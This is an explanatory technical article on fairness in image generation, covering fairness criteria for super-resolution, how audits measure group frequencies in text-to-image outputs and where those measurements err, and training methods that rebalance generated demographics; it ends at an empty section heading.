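Formal fairness criteria for generating images from an input began with super-resolution, in which a program sharpens a blurry photo by inventing the missing detail. One such program, PULSE, became notorious for turning a low-resolution photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) asked what would count as fair when a program has to guess.

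Let *x*\* be the original photo, *y* the blurry version that the program receives, and *x̂* its output. The groups are *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Jalal and colleagues define three criteria:

- **Representation demographic parity:** P(*x̂* ∈ *c*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*\* ∈ *c*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the same for every group. Whichever group people belong to, they are equally likely to get an output that shows their own group.
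- **Proportional representation:** P(*x̂* ∈ *c*<sub>*i*</sub>) = P(*x*\* ∈ *c*<sub>*i*</sub>) for every group. The outputs have the same mix as the originals.
- **Conditional proportional representation:** P(*x̂* ∈ *c*<sub>*i*</sub> | *y*) = P(*x*\* ∈ *c*<sub>*i*</sub> | *y*) for every group and every *y*. Among all the people whose photos blur to the same *y*, the outputs have the same mix as the originals.

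Averaging over all blurry inputs shows that the conditional criterion implies ordinary proportional representation. Parity often conflicts with proportional representation.

For example, if a population is 80% group A and 20% group B, and every photo is shrunk to a single pixel that carries no information about the group, the program can only guess. The table gives the results of three ways of guessing.

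| Program's rule | A's shown as A | B's shown as B | All people shown as their own group | Share of A in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 80% | 20% | 68% | 80% |
| A or B with equal chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a population is 80% group A and 20% group B, a generator that guesses A at random 80% of the time and B otherwise reproduces the population's mix, but it is wrong for 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Guessing each group half the time makes the error rates equal but shows group B two and a half times as often as it occurs. Always guessing A is the most accurate rule, but it neither reproduces the population's mix nor makes the error rates equal.

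The conflict remains when the input carries some information. Suppose a majority group makes up a share *m* of the population, with *m* above 1/2, and everyone has the same chance α of an output from their own group. The majority's share of the outputs is largest if every error on the other groups produces a member of the majority, so it is at most

α*m* + (1 − α)(1 − *m*)

Because 1 − *m* is smaller than *m*, this is less than *m* whenever α is below 1. For instance, with *m* = 0.8 and α = 0.9, the majority gets at most 74% of the outputs. Equal error rates therefore under-represent a majority unless the program makes no errors about groups.

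### Why the best guess erases the minority

Jalal and colleagues use cats and dogs to explain how a program can become more skewed than its data. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs. Suppose also that the photos are so blurry that even the most catlike one is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Bayes' rule then gives

P(dog | *y*) ≥ (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

The probability of a dog never falls below two thirds, so "dog" is the best guess for every photo. A program that maximises accuracy will never output a cat, even though one animal in five is a cat.

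In experiments with cats and dogs, PULSE turned most images of the rarer animal into the more common one. It used an image model trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats to sharpen photos of 8 × 8 pixels, and turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. When the proportions were reversed in both the training data and the test, it turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and one of 500 cats into a dog.

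Their alternative is posterior sampling. Given a blurry photo, the program works out how probable each possible original is and draws one at random with that probability. For the most catlike photo in the calculation, it would output a cat one third of the time. An approximate version, tested on single-pixel photos of the same animals, got 82% of the cats and 21% of the dogs wrong, close to the 80% and 20% in the table above. The classifier counted 129 cats among the outputs, compared with 125 among the originals.

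At 8 × 8 pixels, posterior sampling made errors on 70 cats (56% of them) and 59 dogs (12%). Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that, with two groups, the method makes about equally many errors on each, so the smaller group always has the higher error rate. A developer who wants equal rates can run posterior sampling as if the two groups were equally common. With more groups, some set of weights also equalizes the rates, but the developer has to know the groups to find it.

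### Parity depends on how we draw the groups

People disagree about racial categories. Jalal and colleagues give the example of whether South Asian and East Asian people should count as one group or two. They prove that parity can't hold under both groupings if the program ever confuses the two groups.

Suppose the program gives white, South Asian and East Asian people each a 70% chance of an output from their own group, so parity holds for these three groups. Suppose it also shows 20% of South Asian people as East Asian, and 20% of East Asian people as South Asian. If we merge the two Asian groups, these outputs no longer count as errors, so 90% of Asian people get an Asian output, compared with 70% of white people, and parity fails. Since we could put any two images that the program confuses into different groups, only perfect reconstruction satisfies parity for every possible grouping.

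The conditional criterion doesn't have this problem. In posterior sampling, the output and the original have the same probability distribution given *y*, so they are equally likely to fall in any set of images, such as "Asian", "South Asian" or "wearing glasses", and the program needs no list of groups. Posterior sampling is also the only method that satisfies the criterion for every grouping, because two distributions that give every set the same probability are the same distribution.

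This guarantee assumes that the program uses the true population distribution, but in practice it uses one learned from training data. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, trained several methods on a set of faces that was more than 80% white, then tested them on averaged 4 × 4-pixel faces intended to contain no information about race. A classifier labelled about 71% of the faces from posterior sampling as white, and about 97% of those from PULSE. When trained on a balanced dataset, posterior sampling produced nearly equal shares of every race except Black, which remained heavily under-represented.

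### Additions and objections

Laszkiewicz and colleagues also propose that each race should appear equally often when the input contains no information about race. This conflicts with Jalal and colleagues' conditional criterion whenever the races are not equally common in the population. For example, if the input is a single grey pixel and the population is split 80/20 between two races, Jalal and colleagues' criterion requires a proportional 80/20 split in the outputs, while Laszkiewicz and colleagues' requires a uniform 50/50 split.

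They point out that parity can coexist with a large skew. For example, with seven equally common groups, a model could produce an output from the right group 50% of the time for each group. Parity would hold, but if every error on the other groups produced a member of the first group, that group would make up half of the outputs instead of a seventh. They therefore test both parity and proportional representation. None of their five methods passed the statistical test for either, even when trained on balanced faces.

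Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, object that all three original criteria consider only whether an output lands in the right group. A program could satisfy all three by producing varied, realistic cats but turning every blurry dog into the same dog picture. The objection is sound for a fixed list of two groups. It doesn't apply to posterior sampling, which satisfies the conditional criterion for every grouping, including groupings by breed or colour, for which this program would fail.

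Perceptual fairness compares whole distributions. It measures the statistical distance between each group's real images and the program's reconstructions, and it counts a program as fair if the distance is the same for all groups. Unequal group sizes make this hard to achieve when the program's outputs as a whole have exactly the same distribution as real images. In an 80/20 population, any distortion in the larger group's images must then be offset by a distortion in the smaller group's. Because the smaller group has a quarter of the weight, its distance must be four times as large, so the two distances can be equal only if both are zero.

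None of the three original criteria covers image quality, as Jalal and colleagues note. A program could show the right number of minority faces and draw all of them badly. Smith and colleagues treat equal quality across groups as a separate kind of fairness, which they call performance parity.

### A text prompt has no original

The prompt "a doctor" has no correct gender to check an image against, so there are no error rates to equalise and representation demographic parity has no meaning. Ohayon and colleagues describe image restoration and text-to-image generation as nearly opposite tasks, because restoration should preserve a person's attributes, while fairness in text-to-image generation often means making those attributes independent of the prompt.

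The two proportional criteria can apply to text prompts only if someone chooses a population to replace the original photos. In super-resolution, that population is the people whose photos go into the program. For a text prompt, it could be the training data, with each caption treated like the blurry photo. Posterior sampling then means drawing from the training images that fit the caption, so a model that copied its data perfectly would count as fair even if 90% of the doctors in the data were men. The population could also be the real workforce, which gives a proportional target but requires all the choices described earlier.

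Image generators don't meet even the first standard. Friedrich and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its training images for 150 occupations. The model's gender mix was within four percentage points of the data for 22% of occupations, further from an even split than the data for 56%, and closer for the other 22%. One possible reason for the exaggeration, suggested by the cats-and-dogs calculation, is that anything that pushes a model toward its most probable output will favour the majority. Smith and colleagues cite a model that drew about 10% women for "engineer", although women made up 25% of the engineers in its training data.

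The result about groupings applies more fully, because a uniform target also depends on the categories. If white and Asian are the only groups, the target is 50% Asian faces. If we split the Asian group in two, it rises to 67%. *EquiSteer* aims for 20% white faces because it uses five racial classes, and with FairFace's seven it would aim for 14%. A proportional target for Asian faces stays the same however we divide the group, because the shares of its subgroups, such as South Asian and East Asian people, add up to the share of Asian people.

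That stability has a drawback. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that proportional criteria treat individuals equally and so represent groups according to their size, which conflicts with the view that historically oppressed minorities deserve particular attention. Acting on that view requires specifying which groups should receive that attention.

Jung and colleagues try to check many groupings at once by measuring the largest gap between the outputs and the reference across a family of groups, including combinations such as older Asian women. The family can't include every combination. In one case they cite, 27 attributes produced more than seven billion combinations, so checking each one would take billions of images. An auditor therefore limits the family to simpler groups and doesn't check fairness toward the combinations left out.

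For a text prompt, we could also treat the picture that the user had in mind as the original, *x*\*. If 80% of the people who type "a CEO" imagine a man and 20% imagine a woman, the prompt is an uninformative input and the earlier table applies unchanged. Drawing men 80% of the time and women 20% of the time would match the mix that users imagined but disappoint most of those who wanted a woman. Drawing each half the time would disappoint half of each group. Unlike a super-resolution program, an image generator can ask the user for the missing detail.

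## How are group frequencies measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

Most audits estimate a model's group frequencies by following the same steps. The auditor chooses prompts, generates many images for each, finds the faces, labels them with an attribute classifier, counts the labels and compares the counts with a target. Every step can introduce errors, and some of these errors are larger than the improvements that researchers have reported for their methods.

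### From prompt to count

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the measured group frequencies. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, paid people to label the gender in about 2,000 Stable Diffusion images. The prompts began "A photo with the face of" and differed only in the last words. Women appeared in 54.8% of the images for "a person", 26.2% for "a human being", 22.6% for "one person" and 18.6% for "an individual". An auditor who used only one of these prompts could have reported either near balance or a heavy male skew.

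The number of images varies too. Liu and colleagues generate 160 for each of 50 occupations, Jung and colleagues usually generate 1,000 per prompt, and Chen and colleagues generate 20 for each of 750 prompts.

A face detector then finds and crops the faces. Jung and colleagues drop images with no detectable face and label only the largest face if there are several, so in a picture of a doctor with a patient they may count the patient. Nizam and Davis lost fewer than 2% of their images at this step. These losses bias the measured frequencies unless the detector misses every group equally often. If it detected 98% of men's faces and 90% of women's, a model that drew equal numbers of men and women would appear to draw 52% men.

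The auditor also has to decide whether to pool the images from all prompts before scoring or to score each prompt separately and average the scores. Pooling lets opposite skews, such as mostly male engineers and mostly female nurses, cancel out, while averaging separate scores does not.

### Four scores for the same mix

Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the observed frequency of group *i*, *q*<sub>*i*</sub> its target frequency and *K* the number of groups. The table lists four common scores and their values when 80 men and 20 women are compared with a uniform target.

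| Score | Formula | 80 men, 20 women | Perfect balance | All images in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise gap | Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> \|*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>\| / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2] | 0.60 | 0 | 2/*K* |
| Squared error | Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)² | 0.18 | 0 | 1 − 1/*K* |
| KL divergence | Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>) | 0.19 nats | 0 | ln *K* |
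| Normalised entropy | −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub> / ln *K* | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues use the mean pairwise gap, Nizam and Davis the squared error, and Chen and colleagues the normalised entropy. Against a uniform target, KL divergence equals ln *K* times one minus the normalised entropy, where *K* is the number of groups, so the two measures carry the same information. The divergence is then in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

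Only the squared error and the KL divergence work with targets other than equal frequencies. If a user set a target of 70% men, the 80/20 mix would have a squared error of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 0.03 nats, but its pairwise gap would still be 0.60. The KL divergence becomes infinite if the model draws even one person from a group whose target is zero.

The scores also treat mild skews differently. A 60/40 mix has a pairwise gap of 0.20, a third of the gap at 80/20. Its normalised entropy is 0.97, which makes the mix look almost perfectly balanced.

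The pairwise gap is easy to misread when there are many groups, because its worst possible value shrinks. To see why, sort the groups from most to least frequent. The sum of all the gaps is then

(*K* − 1)*p*<sub>1</sub> + (*K* − 3)*p*<sub>2</sub> + … − (*K* − 1)*p*<sub>*K*</sub>

No coefficient exceeds *K* − 1 and the frequencies add up to 1, so the sum is at most *K* − 1. Dividing by the number of pairs, *K*(*K* − 1)/2, gives a maximum of 2/*K*, which a model reaches when all its images show the same group. The maximum is 1 for two groups, 0.50 for four and 0.25 for eight.

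With two groups, a score of 0.24 means a fairly mild 62/38 split. With eight groups it is nearly the worst possible, and the most common group must make up at least 86% of the images. Liu and colleagues' results look quite different once we divide each score by its ceiling:

| Model | Gender (2 groups) | Race (4 groups) | Gender and race combined (8 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.67 (67% of ceiling) | 0.42 (84%) | 0.21 (84%) |
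| Emu3 | 0.83 (83%) | 0.42 (84%) | 0.22 (88%) |
| Janus-Pro | 0.90 (90%) | 0.48 (96%) | 0.24 (96%) |

Relative to the range of possible scores for each attribute, Stable Diffusion's race score of 0.42 is more extreme than its gender score of 0.67, although Liu and colleagues call the race score moderate.

### The HoloFair index

Chen and colleagues built their HoloFair index to catch models that look balanced on neutral prompts but not on prompts with loaded words. It starts from the normalised entropy *h* of gender, age and race, and combines the three with a geometric mean:

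*D* = (*h*<sub>gender</sub> × *h*<sub>age</sub> × *h*<sub>race</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>

A single low score reduces a geometric mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. Harmon, one of the models tested, scores 0.98 for gender, 0.65 for age and 0.24 for race. Its ordinary average is 0.62 and its geometric mean is 0.53.

The index is the geometric mean of a neutral score and a near-worst score. The neutral score is *D* measured on 6,000 images from neutral prompts. For the near-worst score, *D* is measured separately on 1,000 images for each of nine loaded words: aggressive, compassionate, gentle, intelligent, poor, professional, successful, trustworthy and unprofessional. The words come from a theory in social psychology that people judge others mainly on warmth and competence. The near-worst score is the 10th percentile of the nine results, which falls between the two lowest. For SDXL,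 the two lowest are 0.26 for "successful" and 0.29 for "aggressive", and the 10th percentile rounds to 0.29.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Near-worst loaded words | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-dev | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Show-o | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bagel | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| SANA-1.5 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Harmon | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
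| SDXL | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Blip3-o | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

SDXL ranks first for diversity on neutral prompts but seventh on the index. Flux1-dev ranks first on the index because loaded words barely change its diversity, although four models are more diverse on neutral prompts. Blip3-o's gender scores for "professional", "successful" and "trustworthy" are so low that more than 99% of the people it depicted must have had the same apparent gender. The score doesn't show which gender, because entropy is the same for 99% men and 99% women.

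Show-o, Harmon, Bagel and Blip3-o are unified models, which can both analyse and generate images. They average 0.56 on neutral prompts, compared with 0.76 for the four models that only generate. Most of the difference comes from race, where the unified models average 0.36 and the others 0.79. On gender, the unified models average 0.87 and the others 0.90.

The middle of the ranking is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for SANA-1.5's near-worst score runs from 0.30 to 0.54, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's runs from 0.36 to 0.49.

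The index also depends on how ages are grouped, which here is under 30, 30 to 59, and 60 or over. All eight models score between 0.55 and 0.66 for age on neutral prompts. A model that generated equal numbers of people from the two younger groups and nobody 60 or over would score 0.63. A model could score 1 only if a third of the people it generated were 60 or over.

Chen and colleagues report a gender score of 0.996 for SANA-1.5 on neutral prompts, which means that women made up between 46% and 54% of the faces. Yet Wei and colleagues found 95.1% women when they gave SANA-1.5 the prompt "a person". Chen and colleagues' prompts specify details such as lighting, background and facial expression, which may have changed the mix. They also pooled 300 prompts, so prompts that skewed towards women may have cancelled out others that skewed towards men.

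### Balanced traits, missing combinations

Scoring gender and race separately can miss a group that is completely absent. Suppose a model produces these 100 people:

| | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17 | 0 | 17 | 16 | 50 |
| Men | 8 | 25 | 8 | 9 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

Gender and race are both balanced, so each has a normalised entropy of 1, but there are no Black women. The HoloFair index would not detect this because it scores each attribute separately, and Fair-GRPO, the training method from the same paper, has the same limitation. Even the normalised entropy of all eight combinations is still high, at 0.90, although one of them is missing.

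Jung and colleagues' score, multi-group proportional representation (MPR), looks for the largest discrepancy instead of an average:

MPR = sup<sub>*c*∈*C*</sub> | E<sub>*G*</sub>[*c*(*x*)] − E<sub>*R*</sub>[*c*(*x*)] |

*G* is the model's distribution for the prompt, and *R* is the reference distribution. Each function *c* in the family *C* assigns a number to every image, E is the average, and sup is the largest value over all functions in *C*. If *c* is 1 for images of Black women and 0 for all other images, the difference is the gap between Black women's share of the outputs and their share of the reference.

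The choice of *C* sets how fine the comparison is. Jung and colleagues often use decision trees, which sort people with yes-or-no questions such as "Is this a woman?" and "Is this person Black?". For trees that ask *ℓ* questions and output +1 or −1, they prove that

MPR = max<sub>|*I*|=*ℓ*</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> | *p*<sub>*I*</sub>(*g*) − *r*<sub>*I*</sub>(*g*) |

Here *I* is a set of *ℓ* yes-or-no attributes, *g* runs over all combinations of answers, and *p*<sub>*I*</sub> and *r*<sub>*I*</sub> are the frequencies of those combinations in the outputs and the reference. The proof is that, for a given set of questions, the best tree outputs +1 for every over-represented combination and −1 for every under-represented one, so every discrepancy adds to the total.

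For the 100 people above and a uniform reference, every tree with one question scores 0. With two questions, the maximum score is 0.50, which comes from the tree that uses "woman" and "Black". Using "woman" and "white" gives only 0.18. The score therefore detects the problem, and the highest-scoring tree identifies the traits involved.

The measured skew depends on which attributes the score covers. For SDXL's pictures of "a terrorist", Jung and colleagues found a score of 0.47 with one question and 0.79 with three, which were about being male, Indian and Middle Eastern. They also tested Friedrich and colleagues' Fair Diffusion method, set up to balance gender only, on a handful of occupations. It cut the gender score by 77%, from 1.18 to 0.27. The score for gender, age and race together fell by only 30%, from 1.89 to 1.32, so an audit of gender alone would have missed most of the remaining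 skew.

### Classifier mistakes

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of women and 95% of men correctly, and a model draws 90 men and 10 women. On average, the classifier counts 9.5 of the women and 4.5 of the men as women, so the 90/10 split appears as 86/14. In general, if women's true frequency is *p* and the classifier is right about a share α<sub>w</sub> of women and α<sub>m</sub> of men, it reports

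*p̂* = *p* α<sub>w</sub> + (1 − *p*)(1 − α<sub>m</sub>)

When labeling is equally accurate for women and men, errors shrink the measured gap between them but leave a balanced model looking balanced. Unequal accuracy can make a balanced model look skewed. If accuracy is 80% for women and 92% for men, 44% of a balanced model's images appear to show women.

Teo and colleagues correct for these mistakes by solving the equation for *p*:

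*p* = (*p̂* − (1 − α<sub>m</sub>)) / (α<sub>w</sub> + α<sub>m</sub> − 1)

In the first example this gives (0.14 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.10, the true frequency. In a test of the correction on real outputs, people labelled about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator, and 64.2% were women. A classifier that was right about 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men gave an estimate of 61%, which the correction raised to 63.8%. For a weaker classifier, with an average accuracy of 86%, the correction raised the estimate from 53.2% to 63.6%. The results were similar for hair colour and for a second face generator. Uncorrected estimates were off by 8% to 10% of the true value on average, and corrected ones by about 1%.

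These errors cast doubt on some published progress. Teo and colleagues cite an earlier method that reported a 2.35% improvement in fairness, but when they tested the classifier used to measure it, the classifier was off by 4.98%. The improvement may still be real. With two groups, if the classifier is equally accurate on two models' images, the model that draws more women also gets a higher measured share of women, so an auditor can still rank the models correctly. But accuracy may differ between the two models' images, or between one model's images before and after tuning, and then the ranking could be wrong.

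The correction has the same weakness because it requires knowing the classifier's accuracy on generated images. Teo and colleagues used accuracies measured on real photographs and found them close enough to those on generated images. But classifiers trained only on photographs can be much less accurate on generated faces. Chen and colleagues' classifier labelled gender correctly in 87% of generated images when trained on FairFace alone, and in 98% after they added other photographs and generated faces.

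Race is harder to classify than gender. On FairFace photographs, Jung and colleagues' classifiers were right 98% of the time for gender, 95% for age and 77% for race, which had seven categories. If a model drew only white people, and a classifier with 77% accuracy spread its mistakes evenly over the other six categories, the normalised entropy would be 0.49 instead of 0. An audit would then wrongly report moderate racial diversity.

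When there are more than two categories, correcting for a classifier's mistakes requires knowing how often it confuses each category with every other. Errors also accumulate when traits are combined. Chen and colleagues' classifiers labelled gender, age and race all correctly in 90% of test images. The 10% error rate makes it difficult to measure a group as rare as young Black women, who make up 0.6% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's portraits.

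### Sampling noise

Even with a perfect classifier, a perfectly balanced model rarely produces exactly equal counts. The pairwise gap is never negative, so chance can only push a balanced model's score up from zero. With *n* images and *K* equally frequent groups, the average score is approximately

2 / √(π*Kn*)

If a model produces two groups equally often, a sample of 160 images will still show an average gap of 0.06 between their frequencies by chance. Averaging over 50 occupations, as Liu and colleagues do, doesn't remove this false gap, because a gap can't be negative and so the errors don't cancel. With the ten images per occupation in the *Exposing Blindspots* audit, the average false gap would be 0.25. This error matters most for claims that a model is nearly balanced. When the true gap is as large as 0.60, chance raises and lowers the measured gap about equally often, so the errors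 mostly cancel in the average.

Measuring combinations of traits takes more images. Jung and colleagues' two genders, two ages and seven races give 28 groups, so 160 images would contain fewer than six people per group on average, and a group may be missing by chance. If we compared all 28 groups, chance alone would give a balanced model an MPR score of about 0.33 with 160 images and 0.13 with 1,000. In their own test, Jung and colleagues treated the score from 5,000 images of CEOs as the true value. Errors shrank with more images and grew with deeper trees.

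Counting the prompts that produce more than one gender avoids the false gap but is very lenient. OpenAI reported this count using 20 images per prompt. With that many images, a model that drew men 95% of the time would still produce at least one woman for 64% of prompts.

### Guidance settings

Since stronger guidance can change who appears, an audit at one setting may not hold at another. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, therefore audit the worst case over several settings. For a guidance scale *w*, let ρ(*w*) be the average probability that a classifier assigns to a masculine appearance, and let ρ\* be the target. With *K* now standing for the number of scales, the score is

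Φ = max<sub>*j*=1,…,*K*</sub> |ρ(*w*<sub>*j*</sub>) − ρ\*|

With *K* scales, *N* samples at each scale and a permitted error probability α, the margin of error is √(ln(2*K*/α)/(2*N*)). For eight scales, 1,000 samples at each and 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.05. A model passes if the whole confidence interval lies within a chosen tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

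Rahman and colleagues applied this test to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without StayFair, a method meant to keep the mix of groups fair at every guidance scale. The target frequency was 0.5, with a tolerance of 0.10.

| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37 to 0.47, fails | 0.16 to 0.26, fails |
| Librarian | 0.41 to 0.51, fails | 0.34 to 0.44, fails |
| Scientist | 0.07 to 0.17, inconclusive | 0.04 to 0.14, inconclusive |

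StayFair cut the worst-case gap for lawyers by about half but didn't bring any prompt within the tolerance.

Generating and scoring one image took about five seconds, so 8,000 images would take about 11 hours per prompt. To save time, Rahman and colleagues drew the samples in the table from a small model trained to predict how the masculinity score changes during denoising. This model takes 0.26 seconds per sample, but training and testing it took 7,600 real image generations per prompt, so it saves time only if auditors reuse it many times.

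The predictions also add an error that the intervals don't include. In 18 of 24 comparisons on the standard model, the predicted scores differed from the real ones by no more than sampling noise. For scientists, the difference reached 0.09 at the highest guidance scale, almost as large as the tolerance. The conclusion that the standard model fails is safer, because its gaps for lawyers and librarians are several times larger than these errors.

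### What a label on a synthetic face means

We can check a classifier's label for a photograph of a real person by asking that person. A generated face doesn't depict a real person, so it has no true gender or race to check the label against. The accuracy figures for generated images therefore measure agreement with human labellers, who also had only the picture.

Nizam and Davis avoid reading race from images because racial categories are social and vary with context. Disagreements among labellers support this caution. Chen and colleagues merged "Middle Eastern" and "Latino Hispanic" into "Others" because labellers agreed least about these groups and the classifier was much less accurate on them. The merger makes the labels more reliable, but an audit using them could not detect whether a model never drew anyone who looked Middle Eastern. The gender classifiers in these audits have only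 two categories, which Jung and colleagues acknowledge is an oversimplification.

Counting apparent gender and race is still useful because representational harm depends on what viewers see. The relevant measure of accuracy is therefore agreement with human viewers. But the result then depends on which viewers provide the labels, and people in different countries may sort the same faces differently.

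### Measuring skin tone instead

Skin tone has the advantage of being visible in the picture. Nizam and Davis crop each face and compute its individual typology angle (ITA), a measure of skin colour from dermatology:

ITA = arctan((*L*\* − 50)/*b*\*) × 180°/π

*L*\* is the skin's lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and *b*\* measures how yellow it is. Higher angles mean lighter skin. The angle determines which of the six Fitzpatrick types the skin is assigned. Nizam and Davis repeated their analysis with the Monk scale, which has ten tones and is designed to cover the range of human skin more evenly, and got consistent results.

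Neither scale removes the effect of lighting. With *L*\* at 70 and *b*\* at 18, the angle is 48°, which a common classification calls light. If a dimmer scene lowered *L*\* to 58 without changing *b*\*, the angle would fall to 24°, which is tan, two categories darker. A model that drew chief executives in bright offices and labourers in shadow would therefore appear to give them different skin tones even if their skin tones were the same. Adding a second scale doesn't correct this error, because both scales use the same pixels.

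The Monk scale also causes problems when programs match a face's average colour to the nearest tone. Jin and colleagues show that the ten tones are unevenly spaced in red, green and blue coordinates. Tones 5 and 6 take up most of the space, so this method assigns many different faces to them. An audit could then find less variety in skin tone than the images contain.

Their own classifier uses the full distribution of skin colours in a face and features of the face's shape, which don't change with the lighting. They report that it improves precision by at least 16%. But it learns the shape features from synthetic faces sorted into six groups by geographic origin, including European, African and South Asian. This brings categories much like race back into a measurement that Nizam and Davis chose in order to avoid them.

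Jin and colleagues count a classifier's label as correct if it is within one tone on the Monk scale, partly because human labellers disagree by about that much. They then combine the ten tones into five pairs for the fairness analysis. If the classifier reads a tone 4 face as tone 5, the label counts as correct, but the face is placed in the "tan" group instead of the "yellow" group.

Skin tone also can't replace race for every purpose. Many East Asian and white people have similar skin tones, so a model could stop drawing East Asian people with little change in its skin-tone distribution.

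## How is a model trained to equalise group frequencies, and what does that cost in image quality?

Group frequencies are measured across many images, but training adjusts a model using individual images. A developer who wants a model to generate more female doctors therefore has to decide which images to make more probable, which to make less probable, and when to stop. Researchers have found several ways to convert an imbalance across a set of images into a training signal for each image.

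### Giving each image a target group

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distributional alignment loss, which assigns each image in a batch a group that it should have shown. The model generates the batch, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face is a woman's. The program then draws one label per image from the target distribution and assigns the labels so that matching them would require the smallest total change in the classifier's estimates. Each image's target is the label it receives most often across the possible draws.

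Suppose a batch contains eight men and two women, and the target is 50% women. The method ranks the ten faces from most to least feminine by the classifier's estimate. It then considers random draws of ten labels, each with a 50% chance of being female, and gives the female labels in each draw to the highest-ranked faces. The number of female labels varies, so the third face gets one in 95% of draws, the fourth in 83%, the fifth in 62% and the sixth in 38%. Each face's target is its more likely label, so both women keep their gender and the three men with the most feminine scores get a female target. The loss skips images whose target is too uncertain. With a cut-off of 80%, for example, it would skip the fifth and sixth faces and push only two of the men toward looking female.

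Two penalties limit changes to the rest of the picture. The first compares each image with the one the untuned model makes from the same starting noise, using CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with text) and DINO (a model trained on pictures alone). It is weakest on the faces that have to change group. The second keeps faces close to real photographs.

The signal also has to travel back through all the denoising steps. When Shen and colleagues computed it exactly in a test, the loss hadn't fallen after 1,000 updates, because the effects of different steps multiply together and become enormous. Training worked when they treated the input to each step as fixed and gave all steps equal weight. Tuning only the text encoder gave the best compromise between balance and quality. Even training five artificial words to place before the prompt greatly reduced the gender skew.

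The loss accepts any target distribution. Shen and colleagues demonstrated this by aiming for 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) assigns targets in a similar way but leaves the model unchanged. Its method, text-embedding steering, first makes a quick preview of each image in a batch. It ranks the previews by how male or female CLIP scores them and assigns half to each gender. It then generates the final images. Between about 10% and 50% of the way through denoising, it repeatedly estimates the finished picture and adjusts the text embedding, the numbers that represent the prompt, toward the assigned gender. A second term in the loss keeps the picture close to the original prompt. Estimates made before this window are mostly noise, and adjustments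 made after it mainly change details.

The test covered six professions on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 100 images per profession and five repetitions. On a score where 0 means equal frequencies, the gender imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.26, and the imbalance among white, Black and Asian people fell from 0.63 to 0.15. But each image took 37 seconds to generate instead of three. The ranking also works only on a batch of images, so a service that makes one image at a time would have to choose the target group differently, for instance at random.

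In Kim and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the distributional alignment loss cut gender imbalance from 0.73 to 0.38 and racial imbalance from 0.54 to 0.20. Steering cut them to 0.09 and 0.14, respectively. The alignment loss, which is the older method, came close to steering on race, and a model tuned with it generates images at normal speed.

### Preferring balanced sets

PopAlign, the method of Li and colleagues, applies DPO to whole sets of images. It needs balanced sets as its preferred examples, but SDXL drew so few female doctors and engineers that waiting for a balanced set by chance was impractical. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 neutral prompts and generated 100 images from each for the rejected set. The preferred set had to be balanced, so they therefore used versions of each prompt that named a gender or race, generating ten images from each version. An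 automatic check removed unclear cases, such as astronauts whose helmets hid their faces.

Computing the loss for a whole set at once would be expensive, but the images in a set are independent. The set's probability is therefore the product of the images' probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. A standard inequality for concave functions, Jensen's inequality, then gives a lower bound that training can maximise one image at a time:

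log σ(γβ′[log(*p*(*x* | *c*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x* | *c*)) − μ])

Here γ is +1 for an image from the preferred set and −1 for one from the rejected set, β′ is a constant, and μ is the average log-ratio in the current batch. In practice, the probabilities are those of single denoising steps.

On balance, training lowers the probability of men, who appear in both sets but more often in the rejected one, and raises the probability of women, who appear mostly in the preferred set. The set itself no longer appears in the formula, and no term measures the model's current share of women. The share at which training settles therefore depends on the make-up of the two sets and on β′, and it need not be 50%.

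On SDXL, PopAlign reduced the gender discrepancy by 0.233 and the race discrepancy by 0.408, while image quality stayed about the same. Li and colleagues also ran a small simulation with three clusters of points, representing a common group, a rare group, and unrelated content, such as trees, that the preference data did not include. PopAlign and ordinary tuning on the preferred examples both evened out the two groups, but only PopAlign kept the third cluster.

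### Balanced examples and equal odds

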